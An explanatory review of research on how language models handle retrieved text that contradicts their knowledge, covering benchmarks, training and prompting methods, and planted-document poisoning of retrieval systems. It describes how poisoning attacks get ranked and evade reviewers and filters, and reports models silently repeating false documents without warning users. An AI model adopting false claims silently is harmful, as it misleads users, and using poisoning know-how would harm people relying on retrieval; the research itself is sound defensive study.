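A model that distrusts all added text would do well on a test that contained only misleading text. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, therefore built a benchmark, MIST, that asks each of 1,000 questions four times: alone, with text that supports a wrong answer, with text that supports the right answer, and with irrelevant text. Their main measure is

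$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{questions right alone but wrong with misleading text}}{\text{questions right alone}}$$

The flip rate was 10.5% for GPT-5.5, 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 12.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 24.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, although that model was slightly more accurate than Opus 4.8 when it answered alone. These rates apply only partly to RAG, because many of the questions test reasoning and the added text includes forum replies and users' own beliefs as well as retrieved documents.

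Training a model only on misleading examples can make it worse at using correct text. When researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B this way, its accuracy with misleading text rose from 54.4% to 63.3%, but its accuracy with correct text fell from 78.5% to 56.4%. The trained model scored 70.9% with no added text, so adding correct text lowered its accuracy.

The paper's own method, SCOPE, trains equally on all four conditions. It raised accuracy with misleading text to 63.1% and accuracy with correct text slightly, to 80.0%. The flip rate fell from 31.5% to 20.6% in this model and from 35.0% to 16.3% in Qwen3-4B.

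This is weaker evidence that the models learned *when* to trust a text. Correct text raised Llama's accuracy by 9 points before SCOPE and by 8 points afterwards, so the training evidently preserved this benefit. But the model may mainly have learned to rely more on its own reasoning.

### Adopting a false answer with or without a warning

A model that follows a false document can still tell the user that something looks wrong. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models do this: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

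The study used 86 exam questions in health, psychology and economics, chosen because every model answered each one correctly in at least 80% of attempts without a document. For each question, a language model expanded a plausible wrong answer into a passage, then rewrote the passage as a social media post, an encyclopaedia-style article and a formal paper. One question describes a man with a stab wound whose symptoms call for draining fluid from around the heart. The false documents recommend draining the space around the lungs instead.

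In the first test, the models received the encyclopaedia-style article and had to write two to four sentences of justification before choosing an answer. Luo and colleagues also included questions from FaithEval and from Xie and colleagues' benchmark. On every set except FaithEval, the models chose the document's answer most of the time. They flagged the conflict in only about a third of their replies, although every prompt contained one. With the psychology documents, they chose the document's answer most often and flagged the conflict least often.

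In *silent adoption*, the model gives the document's answer without mentioning a conflict. In *flagged adoption*, it mentions the conflict and gives the document's answer anyway. Silent adoption was more common, while flagged adoption was most noticeable in Gemini and Qwen. All five models were more likely to keep their correct answer when they flagged the conflict. But doubt about the document could lead to both the flag and the correct answer, so making a model flag the conflict might not correct its answer.

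Luo and colleagues describe silent adoption as a failure to register the conflict at all, but they classified replies by the justification shown to the user. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned conflicts more often in their reasoning than in that justification, so some of their silent replies may have followed reasoning that mentioned the conflict. Claude, by contrast, mentioned far more conflicts in its justification than in its reasoning. A model could also represent a conflict in its hidden states without mentioning it in either.

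The rate of adoption is also hard to interpret because the prompt placed a passage before a question without telling the model which source to use. A model could reasonably treat this as a reading exercise, in which the passage's answer would be correct. But a user who wanted the facts would still have needed a warning that the passage was wrong.

The second test used realistic requests with low or high stakes. For the stab wound, the low-stakes request was to expand personal study notes, and the high-stakes one was to update an emergency department's treatment protocol. Luo and colleagues expected a careful model to carry out fewer of the high-stakes requests and flag more conflicts in them. Only GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 carried out fewer, and the rate of warnings was similar at both levels. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the false claim, while Sonnet 5 refused more often.

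Formality mattered mainly for Sonnet, which carried out fewer requests when the document was more formal and detailed. Across the models, formal documents also made it harder to tell the document's claims from the model's own in the replies.

Plausibility had a much larger effect on warnings. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones. Part of this relationship is expected because the same five models had rated the documents' plausibility, and a model that doesn't recognise an error will both rate the document highly and fail to flag it. This is still unfortunate for users, who are also least likely to notice the subtle errors. The models also occasionally flagged a conflict in documents built on the correct answer.

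### Asking for the model's own answer

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, use a prompt to make the model examine the conflict before it answers. Their method, context-driven decomposition (CDD), has five steps:

1. State the answer that the document implies.
2. State the model's own answer.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they conflict, identify the claim responsible and check it against established history or science.
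5. Resolve the conflict and give a final answer.

CDD was tested on 500 questions about common misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The only document in each prompt asserted the misconception. Accuracy was 15.0% with an ordinary RAG prompt and 62.0% with CDD. The same questions weren't asked without a document, so we can't tell from these figures how many answers the document changed.

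The document is also in the prompt at step 2, so it may influence what the model reports as its own answer. Asking in a separate run without the document, as Xie and colleagues did, would avoid this. But adding that answer to the conversation with the document might make the model less likely to follow the document even when it is correct, since Jeripity Venkata found that models followed documents less often after committing to an answer.

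A larger test used 2,250 questions, each with an original document and an altered one. The table shows the percentage of questions Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly.

| Prompt | Original document | Altered document |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 84.9 | 63.0 |
| CDD | 67.2 | 78.1 |

CDD gains 15 points on altered documents and loses nearly 18 on original ones. At these rates, it would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of the documents were altered.

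Oddly, CDD did better with altered documents than with correct ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that many altered documents still contained evidence for the right answer and that their scoring may have credited hedged replies. The model scored only 44.7% without a document, so the altered documents apparently helped more than they hurt, even with the ordinary prompt. The 78.1% is therefore a poor measure of how well the model falls back on memory.

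A much simpler prompt told the model to use the document but override it when it conflicted with established facts. It scored 73.5% on altered documents, achieving about 70% of CDD's gain. Chen and colleagues also tried using CDD only when a separate check found a likely conflict. This version used CDD on 30% of the questions and scored 68.5%, compared with an expected 67.5% if the same number of questions had been chosen at random. The check was evidently not much better than chance at identifying the questions that needed CDD.

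One experiment tested whether the written steps determine the answer by inserting a statement into the model's reasoning that no conflict existed and that the model would trust the document completely. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The accuracy of three Claude models barely changed, although CDD had raised it by 2 to 5 points. The inserted statement was partly an instruction, so Gemini may have just followed it. In the Claude models, the reasoning that CDD makes visible may have contributed little to the improvement.

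### Planted documents

Attackers sometimes plant false documents in a collection. *RAGuard* (2026) separates such an attack into two stages. The search has to rank the planted passage highly, and the passage then has to mislead the model. The share of answers that change is therefore roughly the share of questions for which the search retrieves the passage, multiplied by the share of those for which the model accepts it. In tests reported in *SilentRetrieval* (2026), attacks generally became less effective as the collection grew, because the planted documents had to compete with more genuine ones for retrieval.

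Human reviewers may miss many of these documents. In the same work, ten people with experience in language-processing research looked for suspicious documents. They flagged 14.7% of the 150 documents from the newest attack, compared with 56.7% of those from an older one. They still rated the newer documents less fluent than genuine ones, so the low rate doesn't mean the two are indistinguishable. Automatic filters can have the same difficulty. *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that a filter that judges only a text's surface relies on features the attacker controls.

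In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead look for groups of retrieved documents that are unusually similar to one another, and remove the most suspicious group before the model answers. They tested this filter against three attacks on three datasets, with five planted documents for each question. Averaged over six models, the attacker's answer still appeared in 0.8% to 16.2% of replies after filtering, depending on the attack and the dataset. The filter also removed up to 10% of the genuine documents, which can resemble one another because they agree.

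These rates may overstate how often the models were misled. Jiao and colleagues count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the reply. In one test, 13% of GPT-5's replies contained the false answer and 99% contained the true one, so at least 12% contained both. Some of those replies may have mentioned the false answer only to reject it.

Planted pages have also misled widely used chatbots. Futurism, a technology news site, reports that a BBC journalist posted a false page about his talent for eating hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating its claims, though Claude was not misled. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* also reports that several chatbots treated bixonimania, an invented condition, as real.

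In both cases, the models probably had no stored answer that contradicted the false claim, so neither was a context-memory conflict in the usual sense. Comparing the document with memory, as CDD does, would therefore have helped little. The chatbots would have had to judge the source, for example by checking whether an independent source had confirmed the claim.

### What a model should do

Researchers disagree about how a model should handle a conflict, partly because they have different uses in mind. Bi and colleagues train models to prefer the document's answer, treating faithfulness to the document as the goal. That goal is right when the document defines the correct answer, as a company's holiday policy or a novel does, or when the user asks what the document says. It is also a reasonable default for recent or private facts that the model could not have learned.

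Jeripity Venkata argues that the task determines which source the model should follow. A developer can then state that choice in the prompt, but the model may not follow it. Jeripity Venkata cites a study by Kaiser Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2 was 89.2% accurate on tasks that required its own knowledge, but only 33.7% accurate when the prompt contained a highly plausible text that contradicted that knowledge. In Jeripity Venkata's own test, telling models to use their own knowledge worked much better for some than for others.

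Rules about authority don't establish which source is correct either. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. This ranking can determine who gets to choose the source, but not whether right to buy began in 1979 or 1980.

Wu and colleagues, who built ClashEval, want models to weigh the document against their own knowledge. Sun and colleagues, who built MIST, similarly argue for selective trust. This approach suits a user who wants to know what is true, provided the model can estimate how reliable each source is. Suppose documents like the one retrieved are right with probability $s$, the model's memory is right with probability $m$, and their errors are independent. If the two disagree, the odds that the document is the right one are

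$$\frac{P(\text{document right})}{P(\text{memory right})} = \frac{s\,(1-m)}{m\,(1-s)}$$

Suppose the retrieved document has a probability $s = 0.95$ of being right and the model's memory has a probability $m = 0.80$. If they disagree and one of them is right, the document is 4.75 times as likely to be right as memory. If $m$ is 0.99 instead, memory is about 5 times as likely to be right as the document. The same document should therefore change an uncertain answer but not a very well-established one.

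In practice, both numbers are hard to estimate. Tang and colleagues note that models are poor at identifying the limits of their own knowledge. An attacker can also make a usually reliable collection unreliable for one particular question. The model's errors and the document's may not be independent either, because the model may have learned from pages that repeat the document's mistake.

Luo and colleagues argue that the model should disclose the disagreement as well as choose the right source. Disclosure matters most when neither source is clearly more reliable, or when a mistake would be serious and someone will read the reply. It is less useful in an automated system that passes on only the final answer, unless the system can stop and ask a person. Users may also start to ignore frequent warnings if the document usually turns out to be right.

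Anthropic's help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* says that the quality of Claude's answers depends on the sources it uses, and advises users to check the ones it cites. But when a model repeats a document's error without mentioning any doubt, a user has little reason to check, because the answer agrees with its source.

A model can weigh the sources and report the conflict in the same reply. When asked about right to buy, the original model could answer 1980, cite the page and add that it had previously learned 1979. The second model, which knows the correct year but has retrieved the false page, could answer 1980 and mention that the page gives 1979. If either model chose the wrong source, the user would still see both years and know what to check.
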